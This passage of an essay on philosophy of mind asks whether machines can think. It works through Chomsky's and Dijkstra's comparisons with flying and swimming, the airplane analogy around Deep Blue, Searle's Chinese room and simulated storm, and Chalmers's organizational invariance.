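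If "think" works like that, it refers to whatever actually happens when a person thinks, and scientists might discover whether the same thing happens in a machine. Chomsky (1992) describes this as asking for the essence of what Peter does when he thinks about his children, plays chess or decides whether to wear a raincoat. He denies that the ordinary word refers to such an essence, and cites Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that we say only of a human being "and what is like one" that it thinks. Chomsky thinks that if people start saying that machines think, a new word will have replaced the old one.

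He also cites Turing as an ally, and some readers have objected. The blog post *Fair play for machines* (2013) reports an interview in which Chomsky took Turing's remark that the question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion" to mean that artificial intelligence was an irrelevant or uninteresting subject. The post calls this a deliberately misleading interpretation. It quotes an earlier passage in which Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, arguing that people forgive a mathematician's blunders when he tries a new technique but would show a machine no mercy. The post explains the imitation game similarly, as a way to stop the interrogator from marking the machine down for its appearance. It also objects to calling the change a decision, since Turing expected social attitudes to change gradually.

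If Chomsky used the remark to suggest that Turing thought the whole subject idle, the charge is fair, because Turing believed that his replacement question could be discussed precisely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But the charge doesn't fit the 1992 essay very well. Chomsky quotes Turing's forecast there along with the remark, and never calls the subject uninteresting. The objection about gradual change isn't serious either. Nobody decided on a particular day that airplanes fly, but Chomsky's thesis requires only that the change was in usage.

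The essay does misdescribe Turing in a small but important way. Chomsky reports him as saying that "the language of 'general educated opinion'" would change, which merges two changes in Turing's forecast, one in the use of words and one in opinion. If Turing meant that opinion would change as well as usage, he supports Chomsky less than Chomsky supposes.

### One submarine in four languages

Chomsky supports his claim about "fly" by comparing languages. In English, he writes, airplanes fly and high jumpers don't, except metaphorically; in Hebrew neither flies, and in Japanese both do. Hebrew has one verb for the flight of birds and another for airplanes and their passengers. Japanese *tobu* covers both flying and jumping, though writers usually use different characters for the two, so a strict grammarian might count them as two words that sound the same.

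Verbs for moving in water vary in a similar way. "Swim" is a manner verb, meaning that it describes how something is done, unlike "arrive", which describes only the result. "Swim" probably sounds wrong for a submarine because a swimmer moves her limbs or body, while a submarine uses a propeller. English has "sail" for vessels and "float" for things that stay up without effort. Russian speakers use one pair of related verbs for swimming, sailing and floating, with *plyt'* for movement in one direction and *plavat'* for movement back and forth.

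| Language | A fish | A submarine under way | A drifting log |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | swims | sails | floats |
| Dutch | *zwemt* | *vaart* | *drijft* |
| German | *schwimmt* | *fährt* | *schwimmt* |
| Russian | *plyvyot* | *plyvyot* | *plyvyot* |

These are everyday uses, but Russian sailors prefer to say that a ship "goes". Dijkstra's native Dutch makes much the same distinctions as English. German uses the same verb for the log and the fish, but not for the submarine.

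Suppose an English and a Russian naval officer watch the same submarine pass. They agree about its speed, its depth and its propeller. The Englishwoman says that it isn't swimming, and the Russian says *plyvyot*, the word he would use for a fish. Neither has noticed anything that the other missed, and they don't contradict each other, because *plyt'* doesn't mean "swim". Studying the submarine further wouldn't show which language is right. The linguist Greg Kobele, in *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)*, draws the same lesson from Chomsky's example. He writes that unless we want to say that Japanese is right about the world in some deep way in which English is not, the question of whether people and airplanes fly has no meaning until someone explains what they mean by "fly".

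A difference between languages isn't enough to make a question verbal, though. Imagine a language with a single word for gold and for pyrite, the yellow mineral that fools prospectors. Its speakers would apply their word to a lump of pyrite, and English speakers would refuse to call the same lump gold. Whether the lump is gold would remain a question of fact, and a chemist could answer it. The submarine is different because the officers already know how it moves. The comparison of languages is useful as evidence that people with the same knowledge can put the boundary of a word in different places. It cannot show that they have all the knowledge that matters. (David Chalmers has proposed a more general test for verbal disputes, which a later section explains.)

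Kobele also describes how an externalist could answer. If the English word "fly" and the Japanese word *tobu* are each already connected with something in the world, we can ask whether airplanes and people do those things, and each question will have a true answer. The question about flying would then be meaningful again, but not very deep, because the answer would only tell us that airplanes do what English speakers call flying, which we already knew.

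It is unclear how much of this carries over to "think". Chomsky names no language whose ordinary word for thinking already covers computers. Mandarin speakers commonly call a computer an "electric brain", but nobody concludes from the name that computers have richer minds where Mandarin is spoken. If linguists found a language whose speakers say that computers think, they would have to ask whether those speakers merely had a broad verb, like the Russian one for moving in water, or believed something about computers that English speakers do not. This question doesn't arise for submarines, because nobody supposes that Russian speakers have different beliefs about them.

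### What remains to ask about a machine

Nintil accepts that whether submarines swim is a question of definition. We might have "a curious debate" over whether a propeller is a bodily appendage, but everyone agrees on what parts the submarine has and that it moves. Nintil objects to the conclusion people often draw when they cite Dijkstra's remark, that the Turing test is enough and there is no point in asking what a machine is really doing. If someone's definition of thinking involves consciousness, or understanding as opposed to parroting answers from a database, the dispute is no longer semantic, because it concerns whether the machine has that property, fully or in part.

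Dijkstra was dismissing the search for criteria such as the Turing test, not arguing that the test was enough. But the objection does apply to anyone who treats "think" as the same kind of word as "swim". It also combines two objections. One concerns whether a machine looks its answers up in a stored list, which is a question about how the machine works that an engineer can settle by examining it. A similar question would arise about a submarine only if we had never seen inside one and wondered whether divers were pushing it from behind.

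Whether the machine experiences anything, as a person with toothache does, is a harder question, because an engineer could know every part of the machine and still not know the answer. Harnad helps to explain why by distinguishing doing, a capacity for performance that others can observe, from thinking, which is an internal state. The relevant facts about swimming all concern what a body does in water, so once we have observed them there is nothing left to find out. If "thinks" implies experience, observing what the machine does may not be enough to tell us whether it thinks.

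Nintil concedes that an engineer can usually ignore all this, since she only wants the machine to do its job. But if a machine could do some jobs only through a process that requires consciousness, Turing's question could become relevant to engineering, though nobody has shown that such jobs exist.

Chomsky does not answer this objection directly in the essay, but he would probably reply that "experience" and "feels" are ordinary words too, which we apply to people and to what is like people. On this view, asking whether a machine feels anything is asking whether to extend those words, and again no fact is at stake. If someone says she means "experience" in a special, technical sense, she has to specify that sense, and she can't appeal to intuition to decide what it covers. Chomsky makes the same point against Putnam, arguing that we have intuitions about whom or what a speaker is referring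 to, but none about the philosophers' technical notion of reference. He also expects scientific inquiry to leave many questions about the mind untouched, and says that "it remains to be shown that these are real questions".

The reply works well against someone who wants to know the essence of thinking but can't say what would count as finding it. It is much less convincing about pain. Occasionally a surgical patient wakes during an operation while a drug keeps her muscles paralysed. A surgeon who wonders whether she can feel the knife has no doubts about what "feel" means, and he can't make the answer no by using the word more strictly. Chomsky could accept this, because the patient is human and "feel" already applies to her in its established sense, while it has no established sense for machines.

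A lobster is a harder case for him. Lobsters are not much like people, and cooks disagree about whether a lobster feels pain when it goes into boiling water, so usage does not settle the matter. But a cook troubled by the question would not think she could spare the lobster anything by deciding to say "reacts" instead of "suffers". She would want to know about its nerves, and whether it tends its injuries or learns to avoid what caused them. A computer has no nerves to examine, and a program trained on human writing can produce the words "that hurts" whether it feels anything or not. If she asked whether a computer feels pain, she would know much less about where to look, but she could mean the same thing by "pain" as she did with the lobster.

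## The airplane that flies without flapping its wings

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Many commentators insisted that it had not understood a single position and only searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) replied that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies "because it doesn't flap its wings". The New York Times printed a shorter version on 14 May under the title "Yes, Computers Can Think". The printed sentence, quoted in the Afflictor blog post *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think*, omits the words "about chess", so the claim looks broader than the one McDermott defends.

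He agrees that Deep Blue is not intelligent, or is only "a little bit" so, because it can't recognize a chess piece or chat about the game it has just won. But he rejects the argument that it isn't intelligent because it searches blindly. He argues that any explanation of intelligence that isn't empty will break it into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, as the activity of a single neuron presumably is not. The steps inside a truly intelligent computer would therefore look as blind as Deep Blue's. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. She isn't aware of the comparing, so the right idea "just occurs" to her and we call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it mechanically make all 10,000 comparisons.

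This is a good answer to the objection that Deep Blue can't be thinking because it only searches, but it gives no reason to believe that Deep Blue does think, which the airplane is supposed to provide. Fifteen months earlier, when Kasparov had lost a game to Deep Blue but won the match, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the same image to say the opposite. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, he says he used to think chess required thought and now realizes it doesn't, because a player can bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

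| | What corresponds to flying | What corresponds to flapping |
|---|---|---|
| McDermott | thinking about chess | choosing moves as a grandmaster does |
| Hofstadter | playing chess well | thinking deeply |

The two men agree about airplanes, and roughly about what Deep Blue can do. To tell whether either has matched the terms of the analogy wrongly, we would need to know whether the grandmaster's method of choosing a move is part of what thinking is or only one way of thinking, and we can't learn that from airplanes.

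### One explanation for two kinds of wing

With flight, we know which parts matter. Birds' wings and airplanes' wings both push air downward, and the air pushes back. NASA describes lift as a force "generated by turning a moving fluid". Discover's *the physics of airplanes* reports a calculation that the wings of a 250-ton airliner pump down about 250 tons of air every second. Lift equals the mass of air moved per second times the downward speed the wings give it, so on this simple account the air has to leave at about ten metres per second to hold the airliner up. The same calculation works for a pigeon, with smaller numbers.

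Lentink, Haselsteiner and Ingersoll (2015), in *In vivo recording of aerodynamic force with an aerodynamic force platform*, measured both kinds of flyer with one instrument. They built a box with force sensors under it. When something inside pushes air down, the air presses on the box. They first tested it with a small four-rotor drone, and the box agreed with an independent measurement to within 2 per cent. They then trained two parrotlets, small parrots weighing 28 grams, to fly between perches inside it. The birds produced up to twice their own weight in upward force on the downstroke and very little on the upstroke. The same analysis, based on Newton's third law and the general equations of fluid flow, applies to both drone and bird.

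A wing doesn't need to flap to produce lift. *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* tested real birds' wings as fixed surfaces and found that most of them, at their best angle, produced enough lift to carry the bird. Three species of the duck family fell short over much of the range of speeds. Birds do differ from airliners in how they take off. Chin and Lentink (2019), in *Birds repurpose the role of drag and lift*, found that parrotlets taking off tilt the stroke of their wings so that drag, the force opposing the wing's motion, points mostly upward and supports nearly half their weight. Airliners don't do this, but the same theory describes both kinds of flight.

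In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford use this history to argue that their field should stop trying to imitate people. Early designers of flying machines copied birds, sometimes down to the beak. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible when nobody knew how birds stayed up, since the beak might have been essential for stability. But progress came when the Wright brothers solved the problems of lift, stability, control and power-to-weight ratio one at a time. In the abstract of a later talk (Auburn University, 2019), Ford says that the Wrights asked about lift and turning where others had asked about feathers. People could recognize the airfoil, the cross-section that makes a wing lift well, in a gull's wing only after experiments with artificial wings had revealed it.

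*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) uses a parable to show what happens without such a theory. On a northern island, the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers who can't define flight agree to say a machine flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses would all fail this Seagull Test. A theory of lift can distinguish the features of flight from those particular to seagulls, which is impossible by comparison with the only known example.

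The airplane comparison seems to rest on the principle that we can justifiably extend a word to a new thing when one explanation of what the word describes covers both the old cases and the new one. The explanation has to be of what the word describes, in this case flying, because the theory of lift also applies to a racing car's rear wing. That wing pushes air upward and presses the car onto the track, so the theory explains why the car stays on the ground.

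### Balloons, stones and rockets

French's philosophers tried a few definitions of flying before they gave up. If flying means moving through the air, a pebble tossed into the sea flies, and if it means staying aloft, a child's balloon flies too. English speakers use the word "fly" loosely in such cases.

| Object | What keeps it up | Does the theory of wings explain it? | Do speakers say it flies? |
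|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | air that its wings turn downward | yes | yes |
| Hot-air balloon | it weighs less than the air it displaces | no | often, though it also "floats" |
| Thrown stone | nothing, once it has left the hand | no | sometimes ("it flew through the window") |
| Rocket | the exhaust it throws downward | no | yes, even to the Moon |

The rocket is a difficult case because, like a bird, it throws something downward and gets a push upward in return. But the explanation "it pushes down and something pushes back" also covers a man standing on a ladder, so the shared explanation has to be more specific if the principle is to exclude anything. The theory of wings is more specific, and it leaves out the rocket, which carries its own gas and works where there is no air.

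So people can use "fly" well beyond the cases that the principle supports without making a mistake, but they can't draw the same conclusions about those other cases. Someone who knows that airplanes and gulls stay up in the same way, and that a gull's wings lose lift when they tilt too steeply, can infer that an airplane's wings will too. We can't infer anything like this about a balloon just because we say that balloons fly.

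Explaining two things with the same theory doesn't force anyone to use the same word for both. A fish's tail and a submarine's propeller both drive water backward, and one theory of fluids covers them, but English speakers still don't say that a submarine swims. To that extent Chomsky was right to treat such questions as decisions about usage. Perhaps "fly" spread so easily to airplanes because people already used it for bees, bats and arrows, which move in very different ways, whereas English already had "sail" for vessels. Someone who accepted a complete theory of thought covering brains and computers could therefore still decline to say that computers think, without being wrong about anything except possibly English usage.

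### When a computer was a person

At least one word for mental work has already come to apply to machines. From the seventeenth century onward, English writers used "computer" for a person who calculates. In 1757 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut, with Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, began calculating when Halley's comet would return, a task that took more than a year. During the Second World War the United States Army employed women as computers to prepare firing tables for its guns, and six of them became the first programmers of ENIAC, an electronic machine the army had funded to speed up the work.

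Hayes and Ford recall that Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European academics, because few people could do arithmetic at all, and that fast mental calculation still counted as an intellectual talent in Turing's day. Now even writers who deny that machines think will grant that they calculate. A commentary on Deep Blue in the Washington Examiner says that computers do not reason or think: "They simply calculate." (Abraham, who holds that a calculator has only moved electrons, is an exception.)

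Calculation also has something like an agreed theory. In 1936 Turing analysed what a person does when calculating. She looks at a few symbols at a time. Those symbols and her state of mind, which is one of a limited number, determine what she writes, where she looks next and which state she enters. A machine can follow the same rules. To add 47 and 38, a clerk adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1 and gets 85. Pascal's machine carries when a wheel passing from 9 to 0 moves the next wheel on by one. The procedure explains why both get 85, and why both would get 75 if the carry failed. Nearly all mathematicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, that such an account covers everything a person could work out by fixed rules.

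That is a better parallel to flight than chess is, but it leaves out whether the clerk knows what the sum is for, or finds it tedious. People could apply "calculate" to machines because hardly anyone thought such things were part of calculating. The precedent can also be read another way. Time's *how hard is chess* concludes that arithmetic "can be done without a mind" and that a calculator adds as a toaster toasts. On that reading, people stopped counting arithmetic as mental instead of accepting that machines could do something mental. Hofstadter did the same with chess, which need not be dishonest, since he may have learned something about the game. But a person who stops counting an activity as mental whenever a machine masters it has ruled out in advance ever finding that a machine thinks.

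### The missing theory

The principle creates a difficulty for the comparison it came from, because no agreed theory of thinking covers people and machines as the theory of lift covers birds and airplanes. McDermott himself saw no "Grand Unified Theory of Thought" on the horizon, and French called the elements of a theory of intelligence controversial. Yazdani and Whitby proposed a science of general laws for "man and machines alike" in *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans* (1987), but ten years later, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), Whitby was still saying that the field needed such an account. According to *Machines of Meaning* (2024), nobody can settle whether a program understands without a definition of "understand" that provides a test.

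Hayes and Ford thought the theory already existed. In their version of the analogy, AI corresponds to aeronautical engineering and computer science to aerodynamics. But aerodynamics explains why a wing stays up and a brick does not, whereas the theory of computation applies equally to a payroll program and a chess program and gives no way to tell which of them, if either, thinks.

Without a theory of thinking comparable to aerodynamics, calling the human way of thinking "flapping" assumes what the comparison was supposed to show. In the 1996 newspaper report, Searle says that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asks whether the computer worries about its next move. He would say that consciousness is essential to thinking, as the airfoil is to flight, while McDermott would probably say it is as inessential as feathers. Hayes and Ford's own history gives Searle some support, because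 before aerodynamics nobody had grounds to say that a bird's beak didn't matter to flight.

One way forward is to look for a shared explanation of some particular mental activity. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a program which imitates the steps people go through when they think a problem through is itself reasoning, though not in a human-like way, because the process can produce new information. This treats reasoning much as Turing treated calculation, and it will persuade people who already believe that the steps are what matters. (The philosopher Carrie Figdor, whom a later section discusses, looks for shared explanations in the models that scientists already use.)

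Another reply is that the theory may come after the engineering, as it did with flight, and the history partly supports this. The Wrights flew in 1903. By the First World War, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, nobody doubted the airplane's practical success, but how a wing generates lift was still a deep scientific problem. German researchers explained lift by circulation, meaning that air moves faster over the wing than under it, as if a current flowing round the wing were added to the oncoming stream. The lift on each metre of wing is then ρVΓ, where ρ is the density of the air, V the wing's speed through it and Γ the strength of the circulation. Bloor's *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* recounts how British experts resisted this theory for more than a decade, even after they had found the failings of their own.

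Whitby reverses this order, crediting working aircraft to a better grasp of aerodynamic principles and saying the Wrights' rivals failed because they built on incomplete theory. The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish knowing how much lift a wing produces from knowing why. In 1901 the Wrights measured the lift of many small model wings in a wind tunnel, so they could predict what a given shape would do without being able to explain it. Whitby's best example is from 1928. He writes that many biologists still believed then that soaring birds rose because the sun heated the air in their hollow bones, but a young glider pilot showed how they really did it by climbing in a column of warm rising air.

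People still disagree about how to explain lift simply. AVweb's *Theories Of Lift* points out that neither Newton's laws nor Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, explains by itself why the pressure above a wing is low. But neither side proposes one explanation for gulls and another for jets.

There are two reasons to be careful with the reply. First, people in 1908 could see that the Wrights' machine was off the ground, so they could say that it flew without waiting for Prandtl's theory. But the two sides disagree about whether someone who watches a machine answer questions has seen it think. Second, the Montgolfier brothers' balloon, which carried people over Paris in 1783, 120 years before the first airplane, was also an engineering success. The theory that explains it goes back to Archimedes and is sound, but it doesn't explain how a bird stays up. Similarly,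 researchers may one day understand in detail how a machine answers questions and still have learned very little about how the grandmaster thinks.

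## The simulated storm that leaves nobody wet

A computer program that simulates an airplane does not fly, however accurate its figures for lift and drag. The American philosopher John Searle thought that the same holds for minds, so a program that simulates someone's understanding of a story does not understand the story. His best-known comparisons, with a storm and a fire, come late in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), after he has argued for his conclusion with a thought experiment.

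### A man who follows rules for Chinese

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Most people would say that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. The program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, but not to "weak AI", the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

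Searle imagines sitting in a locked room while people outside pass in sheets of Chinese, which he can't read. They also give him rules in English for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and some questions, or that he is handing back the answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. He is following the same formal steps as a computer that runs the program. Searle argues that if following them doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either. He later summarized the point in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* by saying that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, what the symbols mean.

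Some AI researchers answered that the man, the rules and the paper form a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, liked this version. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he wrote that such a man would be doing what computers do all the time when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. Nobody looks for a chess program's skill in the interpreter that runs it, so perhaps we shouldn't look for the understanding of Chinese in the man. This explains how the system could understand when the man doesn't, but it gives no reason to believe the system does.

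### A claim about causes

Searle thought people should have been suspicious of strong AI from the start, because computers simulate many things besides minds. Nobody thinks that a simulated five-alarm fire will burn down the neighborhood, or that a simulated rainstorm "will leave us all drenched". Nobody expects to get milk from a simulation of lactation, or sugar from a simulation of photosynthesis. So he saw no reason to expect understanding from a simulation of understanding.

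This comparison depends on what rain does, whereas the cup argument starts from what people say. Searle grants that people say an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, and he answers that "nothing is proved by such attributions". Even if English speakers agreed to call simulated rain "wet", a forecaster beside the computer would stay dry, because running the simulation doesn't make water land on anyone. Searle thinks that a simulated mind likewise lacks the causal powers that produce understanding.

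He locates those powers in the chemistry and biology of the brain, but he thinks that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would also think, and that Martians might think using different materials. Which materials would work is an empirical question, he says, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He denies that running a program could ever be enough for thought, because the same program could run on a system of water pipes, or on a computer that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum designed from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

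Water makes people wet, and we can check that the computer running the storm simulation contains none. There is no similar check for understanding, because nobody knows which features of the brain produce it. Searle relies on the man in the Chinese room to argue that the computer lacks those features. The storm shows only that simulating a process does not always produce its effects, so simulation may still sometimes produce them.

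### Calculations that aren't fake

The best-known reply comes from Sandy, a philosophy student arguing with two friends in Hofstadter's (1981) *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*. When one friend says that nobody confuses a simulated galaxy with a real one, Sandy recalls that Daniel Dennett makes a similar point about simulated hurricanes in his book *Brainstorms*. It appeared in 1978, so the comparison with weather is older than Searle's paper.

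Sandy first suggests that a very detailed simulation could include simulated people, who would experience the wind and rain as we do. But if Searle is right about simulated minds, the simulated people have no experiences and nobody in the program gets wet. Sandy is therefore assuming the conclusion the suggestion should support, and soon admits it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane.

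Sandy asks a better question, which is whether a computer's calculations are "fake calculations" if a simulation is never the real thing. Pat, a biology student, answers that the computer gets the right answers without any understanding. Sandy replies that understanding, or feeling like a schoolchild doing sums, may not be part of calculating. If it were, genuine calculation would need a very complicated program that sometimes made careless mistakes and doodled on its paper.

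Sandy also adapts a joke of Dennett's against the word "only". If a cash register can't calculate because it only spins its gears, then it can't spin its gears either, because it only obeys the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people don't calculate, because they only fire neurons. The joke is a good answer to anyone who thinks that describing the gears is enough to show that the machine isn't calculating. It doesn't answer Searle, who accepts that his adding machine can calculate but denies that it understands what it is calculating.

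Proofs are a stronger example than sums. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) describes the Logic Theorist, a program exhibited in 1956. Its developers watched how people prove theorems in elementary logic and wrote it to work the same way. The program simulated human provers, but its proofs were real, and any logician could check them line by line. Rapaport adds that a program that writes music in the style of Bach really writes music, whether or not the music is good.

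| What the program simulates | What its user gets | Is it the real thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a bill | a total she can pay | yes |
| Proving a theorem | a proof that others can check | yes |
| Playing chess | a game she can lose | yes |
| Translating a letter | a letter she can read | yes |
| Composing a fugue | a score that musicians can play | yes |
| Digesting lunch | figures for the energy released | no |
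| Wetting a street | a map of where the rain would fall | no |
| Lactating | an estimate of the amount of milk | no |
| Pumping blood | a graph of the pressure | no |
| Heating a house | a predicted temperature | no |

Some people would dispute the first half of the table. Chomsky would deny that the program plays chess, and Abraham denies that a calculator adds. But a waiter who agrees with Abraham can still use the calculator's total to bill his customers, while simulated milk can't feed a baby.

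The blog Conscious Entities (2014) distinguishes physical things, which a simulation doesn't produce, from abstract things, which it apparently does. That fits the table, but it leaves no clear place for a toothache, which isn't a substance like milk and doesn't seem abstract either. Another explanation is that adding, proving, playing chess, translating and composing all result in symbols, which computers are good at producing. If that is the whole explanation, the table doesn't help Searle's opponents, because the man in the room produced all the right symbols and, Searle argued, didn't understand them.

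### Properties that depend only on organization

Hofstadter's Sandy suggests a better explanation. Several billion human brains differ physically, yet thinking takes place in all of them, so what matters may be a pattern that they share. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he had written in 1993, turns this idea into a definition. The *causal topology* of a system is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever the parts consist of. A property is an *organizational invariant* if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. (This is a strict version of what people often call a functional property, one that a thing has because of what its parts do and how they fit together.)

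Chalmers gives several examples of properties that don't pass this test. A flying airplane moved to the ground is no longer flying, even if its parts still interact as before. If we gradually replace the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, at some point it stops breaking down food. If we replace the toothpaste in a tube with peanut butter, it is no longer a tube of toothpaste. A hurricane has to involve wind and air, so a computer model of one isn't a hurricane.

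He also defines when a physical system carries out a computation. A simple computation consists of rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that a system in state S that receives input I goes into state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the computation if we can match its states, inputs and outputs with those in the rules, so that being in a state that matches S and receiving an input that matches I *reliably causes* it to go into a state that matches S′ and produce an output that matches O′.

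A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one passenger through and locks it again. A program on a laptop can follow the same rules, with keys for the coin and the push. Both the steel turnstile and the program keep track of whether someone has paid, and they would still do so if an engineer replaced their parts with others that worked the same way. But only the steel turnstile can stop a passenger. So keeping track of payment depends only on how the parts are organized, but stopping a passenger depends on more than that.

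The words "reliably causes" are meant to answer another of Searle's objections, that under a suitable interpretation even his wall is running the word processor WordStar. Someone could label the state of a wall at noon "locked" and its state a minute later "unlocked", but the wall would have gone into the later state whether or not anyone had put in a coin, so it doesn't implement the turnstile's rules. If every wall implemented every program, we would learn nothing about a machine from the fact that it had a certain organization.

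Searle also complained that his stomach can be described as processing information, so his opponents ought to say it understands. Chalmers accepts that digestion implements some computation. But a laptop could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion. He thinks minds are different, because anything that implements certain computations has a mind.

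On this account, adding belongs with keeping track of payment, because a calculator still adds if we replace its gears with transistors. Translation is harder to classify because it also depends on the machine's surroundings. A machine with the organization of a Chinese translator would not be translating Chinese if nobody had ever spoken the language. Chalmers allows for this kind of dependence in the case of knowledge. A person who knows that it is raining would no longer know it in a place where it was dry, even if nothing in her head had changed.

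A simulation does not automatically have the same organization as the thing it simulates. Chalmers says it will if someone designs it appropriately, and his clearest case is a program with a separate element for every neuron in a brain. He accepts that something might behave like a person without having a mind, for instance by looking up its replies in a giant table. So even if Chalmers is right about the neuron-by-neuron simulation, it doesn't follow that Schank's program understood what happened to the hamburger.

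### Whether understanding is like adding or like milk

Searle thinks a computer can no more produce understanding or pain by simulating them than it can produce milk by simulating lactation. He says that pain and love are neither harder nor easier for a computer than cognition, because in every case the computer has only an input, an output and a program in between. He isn't persuaded by the examples of sums and proofs. He says a computer that prints "4" after "2 plus 2 equals" has no idea that "4" means 4, and that its users supply the meaning.

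Searle also considers a case close to Chalmers's best one. Suppose the man in the room operates a system of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and opens and closes the valves in the right order until the answer comes out. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He says they copy the formal structure of the brain's activity, but not its power to produce understanding. Chalmers has to disagree, since the pipes affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons. Discussing a version with slips of paper, he replies that the strangeness of the arrangement shouldn't blind us to its "real, physical causal organization". Each seems to rely on a judgment that the other doesn't share.

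Chalmers also supports that judgment by dividing mental properties into psychological ones, such as belief and learning, which he defines by what they do, and phenomenal ones, which consist in how something feels. If understanding a story means being able to answer questions about it, draw inferences from it and connect it with other things one knows, then understanding is a psychological property, and anything with the right organization has it. Searle would reject this definition because he thinks the man in the room shows that something could play the role of understanding without being understanding.

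Pain is more difficult for Chalmers because it hurts, as well as making people pull their hands off stoves. He admits that he can't define the hurting by what it does, so he gives a separate argument for thinking that it depends only on organization:

1. Suppose that two systems have the same organization but different experiences, because one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips.
2. Turn one into the other gradually, replacing each neuron with a chip that responds to signals in the same way. Somewhere along the series there will be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences.
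3. In the system with more neurons, install a silicon circuit beside the neurons that make the difference, with a switch between the two.
4. Flip the switch. The experience changes, say from red to blue.
5. The organization stays the same, so the subject goes on saying and doing what she would have done anyway. Even if someone flips the switch again and again, she never notices.

Chalmers finds this absurd, because she should be able to notice if her experience changed. He concludes that the supposition in the first step is false and that systems with the same organization have the same experiences.

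Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, answers that feeling may be a physical property like heat. In that case the switch could turn feeling on and off, and nobody except the subject could tell. She couldn't report it, because Chalmers has stipulated that her behavior stays the same. Harnad says that Chalmers's conclusion only repeats what he assumed. This is a fair objection about her failure to report the change, but Chalmers also asks us to believe that blue could replace red in her experience while she goes on believing that nothing has happened, which is odd. The case is less odd if the switch removes feeling altogether, because then there is no longer a subject who could notice the change.

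Dennett had used the hurricane example before Searle's paper. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Dennett (1978) imagines trying to prove a skeptic wrong by writing a pain program or designing a robot that feels pain. He concludes that no machine could satisfy all our ordinary beliefs about pain because those beliefs conflict with one another, not because machines lack some special power of the brain. If he is right, we can't say whether pain is like adding or like milk until we decide which of those beliefs to give up.

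### Doing what thinkers do

Turing's game tests only whether machines can *do* what thinkers do, by Harnad's distinction between doing and thinking. Harnad agrees that people might come to speak of machines thinking, as Turing predicted, but he says this would reduce "thinking" to information processing and leave out what thinking feels like.

The distinction helps show which machines the storm comparison applies to. A simulated airplane fails at doing, because it doesn't fly. A simulated robot in a virtual world fails in the same way, because it can't fetch anything from a real kitchen, so Harnad sees no reason to believe it thinks. But a real robot that could do everything a person can, for a lifetime, would not be a simulation in this sense. Harnad says we would have no more reason to worry about whether it had a mind than we have with other people, although we could not be certain in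 either case.

A program that answers typed questions is harder to classify. It gives real answers, just as a calculator gives real sums, whereas a simulated airplane doesn't really fly. Harnad objects that people can do much more than write. They can go outside to see whether the moon is visible, or dig up truffles and describe how it went. He suspects that people could eventually tell a program without such abilities from a person, even through conversation alone, because talking about the world may depend on having seen and handled it. Other people could prove this prediction false by talking to such a program, but they couldn't do the same for a claim about what it feels.

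Harnad also uses the distinction to explain why people are tempted to make an exception for minds. Anyone can see that the equation x² + y² = r² isn't round, though it describes a circle exactly, and that nothing in a computer model of the solar system orbits a sun. But only the thinker can observe thinking, so people don't notice its absence from a simulated thinker and may suppose that it is there. For the same reason, Harnad can't check a computer for thinking the way we can check a house for heat with a thermometer. He says only that some physical properties beyond computation *may* be essential to thinking, as they are to heating a house.

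## The pot in the fairy tale and the robot with feelings

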